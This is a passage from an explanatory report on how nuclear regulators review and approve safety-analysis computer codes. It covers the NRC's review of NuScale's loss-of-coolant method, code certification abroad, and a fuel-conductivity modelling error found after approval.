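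The documentation must be clear enough for a qualified engineer to follow without asking the people who wrote the code. A theory manual must give the origin of each closure relationship and the conditions under which it holds. Reviewers following section 15.0.2 are also supposed to confirm that the equations and their derivations are correct, whereas Idaho National Laboratory's reviewers of SAPHIRE mostly checked whether documents were complete.

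The evaluation model must be detailed enough to answer the applicant's question. For example, a model that treats the flow in a pipe as one-dimensional can't show whether hot water lies on top of cold.

An applicant may use the same code for several classes of accident, but each class needs its own description and its own ranking of the important processes. Early rankings rely heavily on expert opinion, so the NRC wants developers to revisit them using experiments and calculations.

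When reviewers compare the code with experiments, they look for errors that cancel each other out. The plan cites a code that predicted peak cladding temperature well while emergency water was refilling the core, even though it got the proportion of steam in the core wrong. Reviewers also check the numerical method, because a program's arithmetic can lose or create water even when its equations conserve mass.

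If only a few processes account for most of the uncertainty, reviewers can sometimes check the applicant's estimate with a simple model of their own. In other cases they may need detailed calculations. For quality assurance, they can audit how the developer controls changes and corrects errors. They should also confirm that independent experts reviewed the model at key steps in its development.

The depth of a review depends on how new the method is, how complicated the accident is, how conservative the analysis is and how much the plant has changed. The failure of a coolant pump, for instance, may need less review because it may involve only a few well-understood processes, and data may already exist from full-size plants. But a pessimistic formula in one part of a model doesn't remove the need to review the rest, because another part may be too optimistic.

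In 2013 the NRC proposed a version of section 15.0.2 for mPower, a small water-cooled reactor. The general plan requires both separate-effects and integral tests, but the mPower version required them only if existing knowledge and data were insufficient. This avoids repeating tests unnecessarily, but reviewers then have to judge whether old data from large reactors are good enough for a small one.

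To accept a method, reviewers must be satisfied that it is "getting the right answer for the right reasons". They must also record which areas they did not review and explain why. This record is more useful than the general statement of confidence at the end of the SAPHIRE review, because later readers can see what the reviewers did not check.

### NuScale's loss-of-coolant method

NuScale Power, an American company, designs small reactors that have no coolant pumps. Each reactor vessel sits inside a steel containment vessel, which stands in a pool of water. In an accident, valves let steam out of the reactor vessel. The steam condenses on the cold containment wall, and the water flows back to the core.

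NuScale's first method for analysing loss-of-coolant accidents was for a module producing 160 megawatts of heat. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) found it acceptable in March 2020, subject to the staff's conditions (ACRS, *NuScale Power, LLC, Design Certification Application*), and the NRC approved it that year. In January 2023 NuScale submitted a revised method for a 250-megawatt module. The core still has 37 fuel assemblies and the main dimensions are unchanged, so a core of the same size must release 56 per cent more heat.

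NuScale designed the module to keep the water above the fuel in every loss-of-coolant accident that the plant has to withstand inside the containment. The method therefore calculates the water level, the pressure and temperature in the containment, and the critical heat flux ratio, rather than a peak cladding temperature. Critical heat flux is the rate of heating at which steam starts to blanket the fuel and water can no longer cool it properly. The ratio is this rate divided by the actual one, so the fuel reaches the critical point at a ratio of 1, and higher values are safer.

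NuScale introduced NSPN-1, a new formula for critical heat flux that it had fitted to laboratory measurements. It also began to account for coolant mixing between the hottest fuel assemblies and average ones. The staff, who were reviewing the method for a more powerful reactor, noted that both changes made the results more realistic and less conservative.

In a draft *Safety Evaluation Report by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, prepared for the ACRS, the NRC staff describe several of their concerns. Formulas for critical heat flux traditionally use the conditions at one place in a fuel assembly, but NSPN-1 uses totals for the whole assembly. Those totals behave differently in a test rig and in a reactor, so the staff examined whether the errors found in the rig would also apply to the reactor. The formula also has to work over a pressure range of almost 2,000 pounds per square inch,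 about twice the range of two other formulas the staff compared it with.

NuScale had used the same measurements to fit the formula and to validate it, which by itself would prove little. It therefore split the data into three groups, fitted the formula to two, tested it on the third, and repeated the process until each group had served as the test. The three resulting safety limits were within 0.01 of one another, and the staff accepted the result, as they had with similar methods before. Rotating the groups protects well against a formula that fits only its own data. A test in a different rig would be stronger evidence, because a peculiarity of the original measurements would affect all three groups.

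Perhaps the most serious question was whether the formula would work during a rapid loss of pressure. The laboratory had measured critical heat flux under steady conditions, but when a valve opens on a NuScale module, the pressure can fall by 100 to 350 psi per second. Reviewers of an earlier code, VIPRE, had found that during drops this fast, some formulas predicted the timing of critical heat flux well, while others predicted it too late or not at all. NuScale sent more information, and the staff concluded that the formula's predictions would be accurate or conservative. The NRC removed the explanation from the public version as proprietary, so outsiders can't judge whether it was adequate.

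The draft evaluation imposes 13 limitations and conditions. Applicants may use the method only for the 250-megawatt module and only for the types of accident it covers. They must use version 1.7 of NuScale's simulator, NRELAP5, unless they change it through an NRC-approved process. The method applies only if the water stays above the fuel and the fuel does not reach critical heat flux. If a calculation shows the fuel uncovered, the applicant can't report the fuel's temperature, because NuScale hasn't shown that the code can predict it.

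Some conditions require an applicant to get separate approval for what it assumes about equipment failures, electrical power and any operator actions that improve the result. For NSPN-1, NuScale derived a minimum critical heat flux ratio of 1.15 from its statistics, but the draft sets a stricter limit of 1.20 for certain analyses. The NRC removed all of condition 6, including its title, from the public version.

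Another condition concerns the sensors that start emergency cooling when the water level drops. In a response that the NRC published, NuScale rejected a statement about how its model represented this trigger, arguing that the results either depended little on the trigger point or came from accidents that were not the worst cases. The draft lets applicants use approaches that NuScale had described in detail, but requires NRC approval for any other.

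The draft covers Revision 3 of the method and still had open items. The NRC later approved Revision 5, so the final conditions may differ. According to the NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*, NuScale issued the approved version on 16 May 2025. That was a little over 28 months after it submitted Revision 3.

The NRC took nearly seven of those months to accept the report for detailed review, on 31 July 2023, although its instructions allow 60 days. It may have delayed acceptance to coordinate with NuScale's application for the whole design, which it accepted in the same month. The detailed review then took about 21 months, within the usual two years. Before NuScale applied, NRC staff also sent it a letter on its readiness, which covered loss-of-coolant analysis among other topics (NRC, 2022). They recommended that NuScale consider all their observations before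 choosing a submission date.

### Why the NRC runs its own calculations

The NRC's staff can also run a confirmatory calculation, which is their own analysis of the applicant's case, usually with a different code. In the NuScale review, for example, they ran one for another method, which covers the three days after an accident when the reactor must cool itself without electricity or operators.

Boron dissolved in the water absorbs neutrons and helps prevent the chain reaction from restarting. Steam carries very little boron, so the water that condenses on the containment wall is dilute. If too much of it reached the core without mixing, the reaction could restart. NuScale calculated only a small margin against this but argued that its assumptions were pessimistic. The regulator's staff ran their own fluid-dynamics simulations and concluded that the boron would mix well enough. The Advisory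 Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) accepted this conclusion but recommended that NuScale quantify its pessimistic assumptions.

The NRC maintains several codes for this work, including TRACE, which simulates accidents in the cooling system, and MELCOR, which simulates accidents that melt the core. The staff can use their own code to check an applicant's final answer, and can vary the low-ranked physical processes to check the applicant's ranking. A second team is also likely to notice input mistakes and differences due to the user effect. Running the codes also teaches the staff where such codes tend to fail, which helps them ask better questions.

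However, a confirmatory calculation, like other comparisons between codes, can't reveal an error that both codes share. Suppose both use the same heat-transfer formula, which makes their temperatures 100 degrees too low. A separate error lowers the applicant's result by a further 10 degrees, and another raises the NRC's by 15. The results are then 110 and 85 degrees too low, but they differ by only 25 degrees because the shared error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

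Simulators could plausibly share errors because many derive from the same older codes. NuScale adapted NRELAP5 from RELAP5-3D, an Idaho National Laboratory code, and the NRC developed TRACE by combining the capabilities of several older codes, including RELAP5. Developers of different codes also validate them against many of the same large experiments. The staff also depend on the applicant for much of the plant description.

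*Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* (Dennis, Campbell and Helton, 2018) describes a similar weakness in the NRC's own risk models of American plants. The success criteria in these models specify how much equipment must work, and how soon, to prevent core damage. The NRC took them largely from the industry's models. Some came from pessimistic analyses and others from realistic ones, so plants that should behave alike sometimes have different criteria.

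The number of relief valves a plant needs shows why this matters. In some accidents, the valves must open to reduce the pressure before low-pressure pumps can supply water. Suppose a plant has three such valves, each fails independently one time in 100, and both the company's model and the NRC's assume any two are enough. Both models would then put the chance of too few valves opening at about 3 in 10,000. If the plant actually needs all three, the chance is about 3 in 100, so the models would agree on a figure about a hundred times too low.

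Dennis and colleagues planned to examine the criteria with a MELCOR model of a representative boiling-water reactor. For the relief valves, they proposed varying how many open, when operators act, and how much water comes from other sources. This would be more informative than running another risk code with the same criteria, because it would test the criteria themselves. However, the MELCOR model has its own assumptions, and only experiments can check the physics that all the simulators share.

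### Faster reviews and the risk to depth

The NRC reviewed NuScale's second design much faster than its first. The ACRS concentrated on what had changed since it reviewed the 160-megawatt version. It held 70 per cent fewer meetings with the company and the staff, and wrote one letter instead of 28. The NRC approved the design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. Power Magazine reported that the review had taken less than two years and cost less than expected.

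The NRC and the ACRS made these savings before President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to speed up its licensing. The committee's letter is dated 21 May 2025, two days before he signed the order.

Congress had already been pressing for faster decisions. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. It also reduced the hourly fees that advanced-reactor applicants pay. For some new reactors at existing nuclear sites, it set a target of 25 months for a final decision if the NRC had already approved the design or one closely resembling it.

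The executive order goes further, calling for the NRC to decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type, and for caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover. It reduces the ACRS to the minimum the law requires and directs it to concentrate on issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. If the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already tested a design and shown that it works safely, the NRC is to review only the new risks from commercial use.

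The order also requires the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. It gives the agency nine months to propose new rules and eighteen months, until late November 2026, to finish them. Because the revision includes guidance, it could change section 15.0.2 as well as the rules on accident analysis.

Supporters of faster review have good arguments. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which advocates advanced reactors, proposed reviews of 18 to 24 months and suggested that the NRC consider only one ACRS review per application. It argued that safer designs allow a more responsive process. The group's *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2024) identified the staff's safety evaluation (including ACRS review), the environmental statement and a mandatory public hearing as the three steps that most limit how many reactors the NRC can license. It attributed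 the problem largely to procedures inherited from licensing large conventional reactors.

NuScale's design partly supports this argument. Because the fuel stays under water in the accidents the method covers, the staff did not have to review models of cladding that swells, bursts and oxidises. Long reviews also cost companies money, and extra months do not make a plant safer if reviewers spend them on matters they have already settled. The NRC drew lessons from the first NuScale review about managing schedules and improving its audits and requests for information. It also discussed the problems caused by design changes during licensing, which applicants can do more to prevent than the regulator can.

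But the length of the first review partly explains why the second could be short. During the first review, concerns about boron dilution led NuScale to add holes inside the reactor vessel and place baskets of boron in the containment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had also identified the emergency cooling valves as an important source of risk, and NuScale later completed tests that satisfied the committee. Because unstable flow can wear out the steam generator tubes, NuScale also planned to limit how long a module may operate in that condition. The ACRS expects the first module's startup and early operation to provide further evidence that this approach works.

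A developer of a molten-salt reactor has little test data and may have no comparable earlier review to build on. Passive safety features don't necessarily make a reactor easier to simulate, because natural circulation is very sensitive to small modelling errors. An 18-month limit for every type of reactor is therefore hardest to justify for the least familiar types.

Confirmatory calculations are especially likely to be dropped when a deadline is close, because they are optional. Under section 15.0.2, reviewers must document their findings and any restrictions, but they "may" perform independent analyses. Building and checking a model of a new reactor takes time, so a manager who is short of staff could skip the calculations without breaking any instruction. The final evaluation might look almost the same even though nobody outside the company had calculated the accident.

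Developers can avoid some of this pressure by submitting topical reports early, since the 18-month limit applies to licence applications. A developer whose loss-of-coolant method took 28 months to review, as NuScale's did, would have to submit it at least ten months before applying. The staff would then have time for their own calculations, but the design could still change.

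## Code certificates and case-by-case review in other countries

An American company can ask the NRC to approve a method in a topical report before applying for a licence, but it doesn't have to. Russia requires a separate review of the code. Regulators in Finland, Hungary and the UK judge a code only as part of the safety case for a particular plant, and do not approve the code itself.

The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), in which national regulators worked together on new reactor designs, compared the rules in Russia, China, Finland and Hungary in *Regulatory approaches related to accidents and transients analyses* (2019). All four countries operate VVERs, a Russian family of pressurised-water reactors. The comparison relies on the regulators' own answers to a questionnaire, so it is better evidence of what the rules require than of how well people follow them.

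### Russian certificates

Under Russian law, an applicant may use a code for safety analysis only if the regulator's technical support organisation has reviewed it before licensing begins. The regulator is Rostechnadzor, and the support organisation is the Scientific and Engineering Centre for Nuclear and Radiation Safety (SEC NRS). An expert council at SEC NRS has reviewed codes since 1991. Bogdan and Shevchenko (2013), who both worked at SEC NRS, report in *Approaches of regulatory authorities of countries with developed nuclear power* that 330 codes had certificates by August 2013.

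The developer submits a report on the code's verification and validation. Experts review the report and run the code on test problems. One of the council's seven technical boards, each responsible for one kind of calculation, then discusses the experts' findings and makes a recommendation. A steering committee makes the decision and settles disagreements, including those between the experts and the developer. By 2019 the council's members came from sixty nuclear industry organisations, as well as from universities and the Academy of Sciences. Because the field is so specialised, some members probably work for organisations that write or use the codes.

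The developer must show that the results in the report came from the frozen version submitted for review, as the NRC also expects. Otherwise the developer could validate one version and submit another, or pick whichever version did best on each experiment.

The certificate states how large the code's errors are, so the rules specify which comparisons developers may use to estimate them. Developers must compare the code with exact mathematical solutions, but they can't use the results for this estimate because the solutions don't describe a real plant. They can't use separate-effects tests either. They may use errors found in integral tests if they allow for the differences between the test rig and the plant. They may also use errors found at real plants, where few measurements are available.

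A developer can also compare the code with one that already has a certificate. The resulting error counts only if the older code has been validated against both integral tests and a real plant. Without that condition, developers could check each new code against the previous one and never compare any of them with measurements again.

In 2019 the Russian rules required an error estimate but did not prescribe a method. SEC NRS accepted a method in which the analyst estimates a range for the calculated value and a range for the measured value at each moment of the test, then takes the largest possible difference between the two values as the error. If the calculated temperature is 980 to 1,020°C and the measured one is 1,040 to 1,100°C, the error is 120 degrees, although the midpoints are only 70 degrees apart. The largest error at any point in the test becomes the code's stated error.

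Before making this comparison, the analyst matches up the stages of the accident, so that a code that predicts the right events slightly late doesn't appear to have the wrong temperature throughout. The resulting temperature error is more meaningful but leaves out the delay, which could matter if operators have only a few minutes to act. SEC NRS also reported that developers quite often use experiments with no information about measurement uncertainty. Experts then have to estimate the uncertainty, which SEC NRS called very subjective. A precise figure on a certificate may therefore depend partly on an expert's judgement.

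The certificate names the type of facility, the quantities the code may calculate, and the operating states and accidents it covers. It also states the code's accuracy and the limits and conditions of use, describes the equations and numerical methods, and lists the databases the code uses and the users the developer has approved.

The developer's evidence is reassessed every ten years to take account of new experiments and experience of using the code. SEC NRS's *База аттестационных паспортов ИТОГИ 2024*, the register of certificates at the end of 2024, shows that ten-year terms were still in use. For example, the certificate for ZENIT-95, which calculates stresses in nuclear equipment, runs from August 2023 to August 2033 and replaced an expired one from February 2003. The entry doesn't mention a reassessment during the twenty years between them, though the older certificate may have had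 different terms. By October 2024, SEC NRS had added four supplements and an amendment to the new certificate, so anyone relying on it has to read six documents together.

### China's assessment centre and the rule for imported codes

China also reviews codes under a formal procedure. Its regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, assigns the work to a technical support organisation, the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center. In December 2017 the center set up an institute to assess safety-analysis software and run checking calculations. The institute had 45 staff when MDEP described it.

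In the same month the regulator issued a trial edition of a guide for codes that Chinese organisations develop themselves. The guide covers the ranking of physical phenomena and software quality assurance in some detail, and MDEP recommended both parts to other countries. Before then, the regulator had mostly questioned applicants about their codes while reviewing particular projects, such as the American AP1000 and the French EPR.

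In China, a company that wants to use an imported code must show that the exporting country's nuclear regulator has approved it and explain why it is suitable for the Chinese project. China's regulator can order a special review of suitability if it thinks one is necessary. Relying on the foreign approval saves Chinese reviewers from repeating work, but they also inherit any mistakes the foreign regulator made. The explanation of suitability matters most when the plant differs from those the foreign regulator considered. For example, approval of a code for a reactor with pumps is weak support for using it on one that relies on natural circulation.

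The rule is also hard to apply to codes from countries whose regulators don't approve codes. The developer of a Finnish or British code could cite safety cases the regulator accepted that used the code, but not an approval of the code itself. MDEP doesn't explain whether China would accept those safety cases instead.

For its own calculations, the Chinese center has obtained codes from the NRC and is developing others. The new codes could be valuable for checking American designs, because an NRC code and an American vendor's code may derive from the same earlier codes and contain the same errors.

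SEC NRS publishes its main findings on its website, but the Chinese regulator keeps the assessment process closed to protect intellectual property. An outsider may therefore know that a code passed in China but be unable to find out what doubts the reviewers had.

### Finland and Hungary

The Finnish regulator, STUK, told MDEP that it does not license or certify codes for accident analysis. The company that uses a code must make sure the code is properly verified, and the safety analysis report must justify the method. The report must describe the plant model, including how the analysts divided the plant into cells, in enough detail for someone else to check the analysis. If the code uses formulas fitted to experiments on a particular plant or fuel, the applicant must present the measurements behind them. Where no reliable calculation method exists, the applicant must show by experiment that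 the design is safe.

STUK has its own models of the Loviisa plant and the Olkiluoto 3 reactor and can run them at short notice to test the applicant's conclusions. This lets it require somewhat less verification of the applicant's code, which seems reasonable when the two codes differ enough that a mistake in one would not appear in the other.

In Hungary, the licensee attaches a description of each code to its safety report. The description gives the code's name, version, structure, inputs and outputs, and includes a validation report. The rules also require a person or group independent of the analysts to verify the analysis models, so this check happens before the regulator sees the case. The regulator reviews the manuals but does not test the code.

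The regulator told MDEP that it lacked the people and resources to do independent calculations. For existing reactors, it hires technical support organisations. It expected this to be difficult for a planned new plant, because the country had few organisations with the right skills and the licensee was already using them. If the regulator hired the same organisations, experts might have to review their own colleagues' work, but it may have no one else to ask.

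### What a UK safety case should include

The UK's list of documents is more detailed. In its guide of April 2026, ONR names the records that a company using a complex code should keep, as appropriate:

- the company's general method for validating codes
- a ranked list of the phenomena that dominate each stage of the accident
- comparisons with experiments, exact solutions, benchmarks and other codes, with an evaluation of the code's biases and errors
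- a manual of the equations, assumptions, numerical methods and correlations
- a user manual
- the limits within which the method applies
- any correlations that the analysts added to an off-the-shelf code
- the plant models, including the division into cells and the users' inputs
- the uncertain quantities, particularly in best-estimate calculations, and the reasons for the range given to each
- the training records and qualifications of the developers or users
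- the quality assurance procedures and how people followed them, including tests of the models and of any automated scripts.

ONR also wants the documents to identify gaps and unfavourable evidence. It tells inspectors not to expect the full set for every code, since a company will more often submit a summary. Simple calculations also need much less documentation. The licensee must also keep a record of its checks on any outside supplier.

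Under the 2024 guide, which this one replaced, ONR asked for a validation report on each code. The contents were mostly similar, but the requirements for recording the exact software were stricter. ONR wanted the report to include details of the hardware and the version numbers of the compiler and supporting libraries, because the same source code can give slightly different results on another system. The new guide leaves version control and the effects of different hardware to the company's quality procedures. This gives companies more flexibility, but an inspector may have to ask for information that the older report would have contained.

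ONR doesn't approve codes, but expert committees in the British nuclear industry do. According to the 2024 guide, these committees examine methods developed in the industry and usually approve a particular version for specified uses. An approval can give ONR's inspectors some confidence, but it doesn't bind them.

### Who may run the code

Regulators also disagree about whether to control the people who use a code. In Russia, the developer or the organisation that holds the certificate assesses users. In other countries, the regulator or the licensee is more involved. A developer knows best what its users need to understand, but if it sells the code, it has a commercial reason not to turn customers away.

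| Country | Separate decision on the code? | Who can run calculations for the regulator? | Control of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes, before licensing | SEC NRS | The developer or certificate holder assesses them |
| China | Yes, with a special rule for imported codes | The Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center | Guidance calls for training, experience and, if possible, practice on standard problems |
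| Finland | No | STUK and outside organisations | The licensee sets requirements, and STUK inspects and audits |
| Hungary | No | Outside organisations | The regulator joins the licensee's audits and inspects users |
| UK | No | ONR or a contractor | The licensee keeps records, which inspectors may sample |

The entries for the first four countries date from 2019. Some details may have changed since then, especially in China, where the guide was a trial edition, but the broad division still exists. *Regulatory Perspectives on Analytical Codes and Methods for Advanced Reactors* (Klein-Hessling, Drzewiecki and colleagues, 2022) presented the first results of a survey by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), with answers from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Russia, the UK and the United States. Some of these countries required certification, and some required qualified users or organisations.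 The NEA's full report, published under the same title in June 2025, again identifies certification and user qualification as points on which regulators differ.

The regulators agreed more closely about severe accidents. They expected developers of advanced reactors to simulate such accidents even when the developers claimed the design was inherently safe.

### Reuse, cost and fit to the plant

The main advantage of a certificate is that several applicants can use it. Suppose a separate review of a code takes 12 person-years, and checking its use at each plant takes another 2. If a regulator without certificates spends 6 person-years on the code in every safety case, the two systems take the same amount of work for three plants. With more than three, certification takes less. It would therefore save more work in Russia, which has more than thirty power reactors, than in Finland, which has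 five, or Hungary, which has four.

However, regulators that don't issue certificates can still build on earlier reviews. ONR tells its inspectors to take account of earlier assessments and concentrate on what is new. If the first review takes 6 person-years and each later one takes 3, certification doesn't break even until the ninth plant.

Certification can also be slow. Bogdan and Shevchenko report that the NRC took three years to review ARCADIA, a code for analysing reactor cores, and that the Russian council takes about as long to review similar codes. In Russia the developer has to allow for this time before licensing begins. In a case-by-case system the regulator can review the code alongside the rest of the safety case, but the applicant may discover only after spending heavily on the design that the code isn't good enough.

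Case-by-case review works better when plants differ, because the reviewers see the code, the plant model and the accident together. Bogdan and Shevchenko describe an example from France, where in 2011 the regulator considered a new code, MTC 3D, for analysing accidents at the EPR. On the advice of its technical support organisation, the regulator refused to let the operator use the code for a broken steam pipe combined with the shutdown of a main coolant pump. The operator had submitted extra evidence, but the experts found that insufficient too. Reviewers judging the code in general might not have asked whether it was suitable for this particular accident.

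A Russian certificate lists the accidents it covers, so it can be just as narrow if whoever writes it foresees the problem. But it can't describe every later change to a plant, so Russian rules require more validation when, for example, an operator introduces a new type of fuel or raises the reactor's power.

### Reading too much into a certificate

The word "certified" can lead people to trust a code beyond what the reviewers examined. A certificate's error estimate comes from the developer's validation calculations, and because of the user effect, another analyst may get much larger errors. The Russian procedure also does not include a regulatory review of the theory and user manuals, so a certificate does not show that the instructions are clear.

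Translation adds another risk. Bogdan and Shevchenko explain that the Russian rules use one word, *верификация* (verification), for both verification and validation. A Russian engineer who reads that a foreign code has been "verified" could wrongly assume that it has also been compared with experiments.

Case-by-case review doesn't remove this risk. When a well-established code first appears in a UK safety case, ONR tells inspectors to consider its international recognition and focus on what is new about its use. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a code can gain a good reputation over many safety cases without anyone writing down a single set of limits for it. A reviewer in Russia can at least compare a new calculation with the limits on the code's certificate.

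Rostechnadzor can also ask SEC NRS to run independent calculations during the licensing review, even when the applicant's code has a certificate. SEC NRS had about fifty codes for this work in 2019, most of them different from the applicants' own.

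## What an approval covers, and errors found after it

The limits on an approval define the code's range of application, the set of uses for which reviewers have accepted the evidence. A Russian certificate lists these limits, while the NRC attaches them to a topical report. New measurements can show, sometimes decades later, that the evidence did not support the whole range.

### The five parts of a range

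A complete statement of the range specifies:

- the type of reactor, including features that affect the accident, such as whether pumps or natural circulation move the water
- the class of accident
- the physical conditions, such as pressure, heating rate and the age of the fuel
- the version of the code
- the options a user may choose for that kind of calculation.

A calculation has to satisfy all five. One that uses NuScale's method for the right module and the right accident, but with an unapproved version of the simulator, is outside the range.

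The developer of a general-purpose simulator such as RELAP5 has to state the range of conditions it is intended for, and NRC reviewers check that the code's tests support that range. Without that statement, a user could easily use the simulator outside its intended range, because a simulator will often calculate a temperature for conditions that nobody has tested.

The physical conditions are the hardest part to write down. Suppose a developer has tested a code on new fuel at high power and on old fuel at low power. Together the tests cover the full range of power and fuel age, but none covers old fuel at high power. Ken Geelhood of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described the problem to members of the ACRS, the NRC's advisory committee, in February 2013. His laboratory maintains FRAPCON, the NRC's own code for predicting how fuel rods behave. In the NRC's transcript, *Advisory Committee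 on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), he compares the conditions for which FRAPCON is validated to a box, with less data near its edges.

### An approved code and older fuel

Burnup measures how heavily a reactor has used its fuel, as the heat produced per tonne of uranium, in gigawatt-days. In 2013 the American licensing limit was 62. If an owner wanted to leave fuel in the reactor until it reached 75, the approval would no longer apply, even if the reactor, the accident, the code version and the options all stayed the same. Geelhood was comfortable using FRAPCON up to about 70, but beyond that he had few measurements of fuel temperature or of the gas that escapes from the pellets. Paul Clifford of the NRC told the same meeting that a company seeking higher burnup would have to supply the missing data.

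The limit of 62 is also an average over the whole rod. Plutonium builds up near the surface of each pellet, so burnup at the edge can reach 100 to 150 when the rod's average is 62. If burnup at the edge rose in proportion, it would be roughly 120 to 180 at an average of 75. A range that gives only the average therefore gives little information about the edge, where conditions are most extreme.

A new type of fuel could be outside the range from its first day in the reactor. Additives in the pellets can change how they conduct heat, and formulas fitted to ordinary pellets may then be wrong at any burnup. Reviewers will have to deal with such cases. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2023-02* (2023) concerns the schedule for licensing accident-tolerant fuels, more highly enriched fuels and fuels for higher burnup. New temperature data will be harder to get because the Halden research reactor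 in Norway, which Geelhood relied on for such data, closed in 2018.

### Reviewing a change to the code

Developers also change the code itself, to correct a mistake or add a better formula. The NRC, like the Russian regulator, ties its approval to a frozen version, so a vendor can't replace a formula in an approved fuel code without the staff's agreement. Reviewers can review only the new material if it doesn't invalidate the earlier approval or its range. Otherwise they must review the whole model. They must also explicitly address any restrictions from the earlier approval, which prevents those restrictions from being dropped unnoticed.

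This lighter treatment of small changes was not in the first draft of guide 1.203. The NRC began the guide after its inquiry at the Maine Yankee plant and the ACRS's review of the AP600 reactor design raised concerns about how the NRC reviewed codes. According to *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2* (2002), a letter from the ACRS, most of the important public comments on the draft asked how much of the process applied to small changes in approved methods. At a workshop, industry representatives objected to the burden. The NRC staff then added a section on a graded approach and left the rest of the guide largely unchanged. The ACRS agreed with the addition, and the NRC issued the final guide in December 2005.

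Under the graded approach, the four attributes listed earlier determine how much of the full review a change needs:

- Novelty of the change. A new formula for heat transfer in a well-tested model may need only a few of the original tests. Replacing a model that treats steam and water as a mixture with one that follows them separately needs an extensive review.
- Complexity of the event. The developer has to test only the processes that matter in that event.
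- Degree of conservatism. The developer can do less testing if the method is very pessimistic as a whole, and has to show by how much. It also helps if the new version gives more pessimistic results than the old one.
- Extent of plant changes. Most changes leave the plant within the method's range. Exceptions include a new design of fuel bundle, a higher peak heating rate, and reliance on a different shutdown signal that the code must now predict accurately.

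Even for a small change, the developer may have to rerun two groups of tests. One group covers the processes the change affects, and the other checks that the change hasn't disturbed anything else. If the change corrects an error, someone must also work out its effect on the analyses that support existing licences.

The graded approach is a sensible way to use reviewers' time. But all four attributes apply to a proposed change, so they don't trigger re-examination of a code whose owner proposes no changes.

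### The duty to report errors

American rules partly fill this gap for emergency cooling. The NRC regulation 10 CFR 50.46 limits peak cladding temperature to 2,200°F. It also requires a plant's owner to estimate how each error or change in its evaluation model affects that temperature, and to report these estimates at least once a year.

An error is significant if it changes the calculated temperature by more than 50°F (about 28°C) in either direction. Under the rule in force at the time of the case below, the owner had 30 days to report a significant error and submit a schedule for a new analysis or other action. If the corrected result broke a limit, the owner also had to propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

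Owners must add up the sizes of successive errors without letting them cancel. If one correction raises the temperature by 30 degrees and another lowers it by 25, the net change is 5 degrees, but the total for reporting is 55, and the owner must report within 30 days. This is reasonable because two large corrections in opposite directions still suggest that the model is less reliable than people thought.

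The 50-degree threshold triggers a report but doesn't measure danger. A rise of 60 degrees matters little at a plant with a calculated peak of 1,700°F, while a rise of 40 degrees would push a plant with a calculated peak of 2,170°F over the limit.

A separate regulation, Part 21, requires vendors to report errors that are important to safety. Chris Jackson of the NRC told ACRS members that people interpret both "error" and "important to safety" in different ways. A code that never included a physical effect may still do exactly what its approved description requires, so a vendor could argue that it contains no error.

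### Fuel that conducts heat less well with age

This happened with the thermal conductivity of nuclear fuel. The pellets are made of uranium dioxide, which conducts heat poorly even when new. In the reactor, radiation damages the material, fission products build up in it and the pellets crack, all of which makes it harder for heat to get out.

In a simple solid pellet, the centre is hotter than the surface by q/(4πk), where q is the heat produced per metre of rod and k is the conductivity. With q at 20,000 watts per metre and k at 3 watts per metre per degree, the difference is about 530°C. If the conductivity falls by a quarter, the difference rises by a third, to about 707°C. A code that keeps the original conductivity would underestimate the centre temperature by about 177°C. This matters in a loss-of-coolant accident because hotter fuel holds more heat, which passes into the cladding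 once the cooling water is lost.

Vendors developed many of their fuel codes in the early 1980s, when measurements of how irradiation reduces the fuel's thermal conductivity were inconclusive, and the codes left the effect out. During the 1990s, instruments inside fuel rods at Halden provided convincing evidence of it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory added the effect to FRAPCON in 1997, using experiments on unirradiated fuel containing simulated fission products. Later measurements on irradiated fuel showed a larger drop in conductivity, and the laboratory revised the model in 2003.

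On 8 October 2009, the NRC issued Information Notice 2009-23 to warn the industry about codes the agency had approved before 1999. Information notices don't require owners to act or reply.

In December 2011 Westinghouse told the NRC that, at one pressurised-water reactor, the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature in the worst loss-of-coolant accident by more than 100°F. On 13 December the NRC issued Information Notice 2011-21, which warned that the error could raise the results for some plants above 2,200°F.

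Early in 2012 the NRC went further and sent formal letters demanding information from the owners of 11 reactors. It uses such letters to help decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. All 11 reactors, including both units at Beaver Valley, D.C. Cook, Catawba and McGuire, had reported peak temperatures above 2,000°F. Watts Bar used the same kind of Westinghouse method but had a peak below 2,000°F, and its owner received the letters only for information, according to an NRC email.

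By February 2013 the NRC had received 50 to 60 reports on the problem. Jackson said the estimated effect was small or absent in some cases and as much as 200 or 300 degrees in others.

Correcting the codes took much longer than issuing the warnings. GE and Westinghouse had already introduced new codes for boiling-water reactors. For pressurised-water reactors, some vendors were adding a penalty to the old results, and Westinghouse had not yet submitted its replacement code, PAD5, which NRC staff hoped to approve by 2015. Several owners had promised to redo their accident analyses between 2015 and 2017, but the staff pointed out that the owners could change those dates.

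### Why earlier reviews missed it

The first reviewers had little chance of finding the problem. Before 1990, the publicly available Halden temperature data only went up to a burnup of about 40. When the NRC approved GSTRM, an old GE fuel code, there were no high-burnup measurements for reviewers to check its fuel temperatures against.

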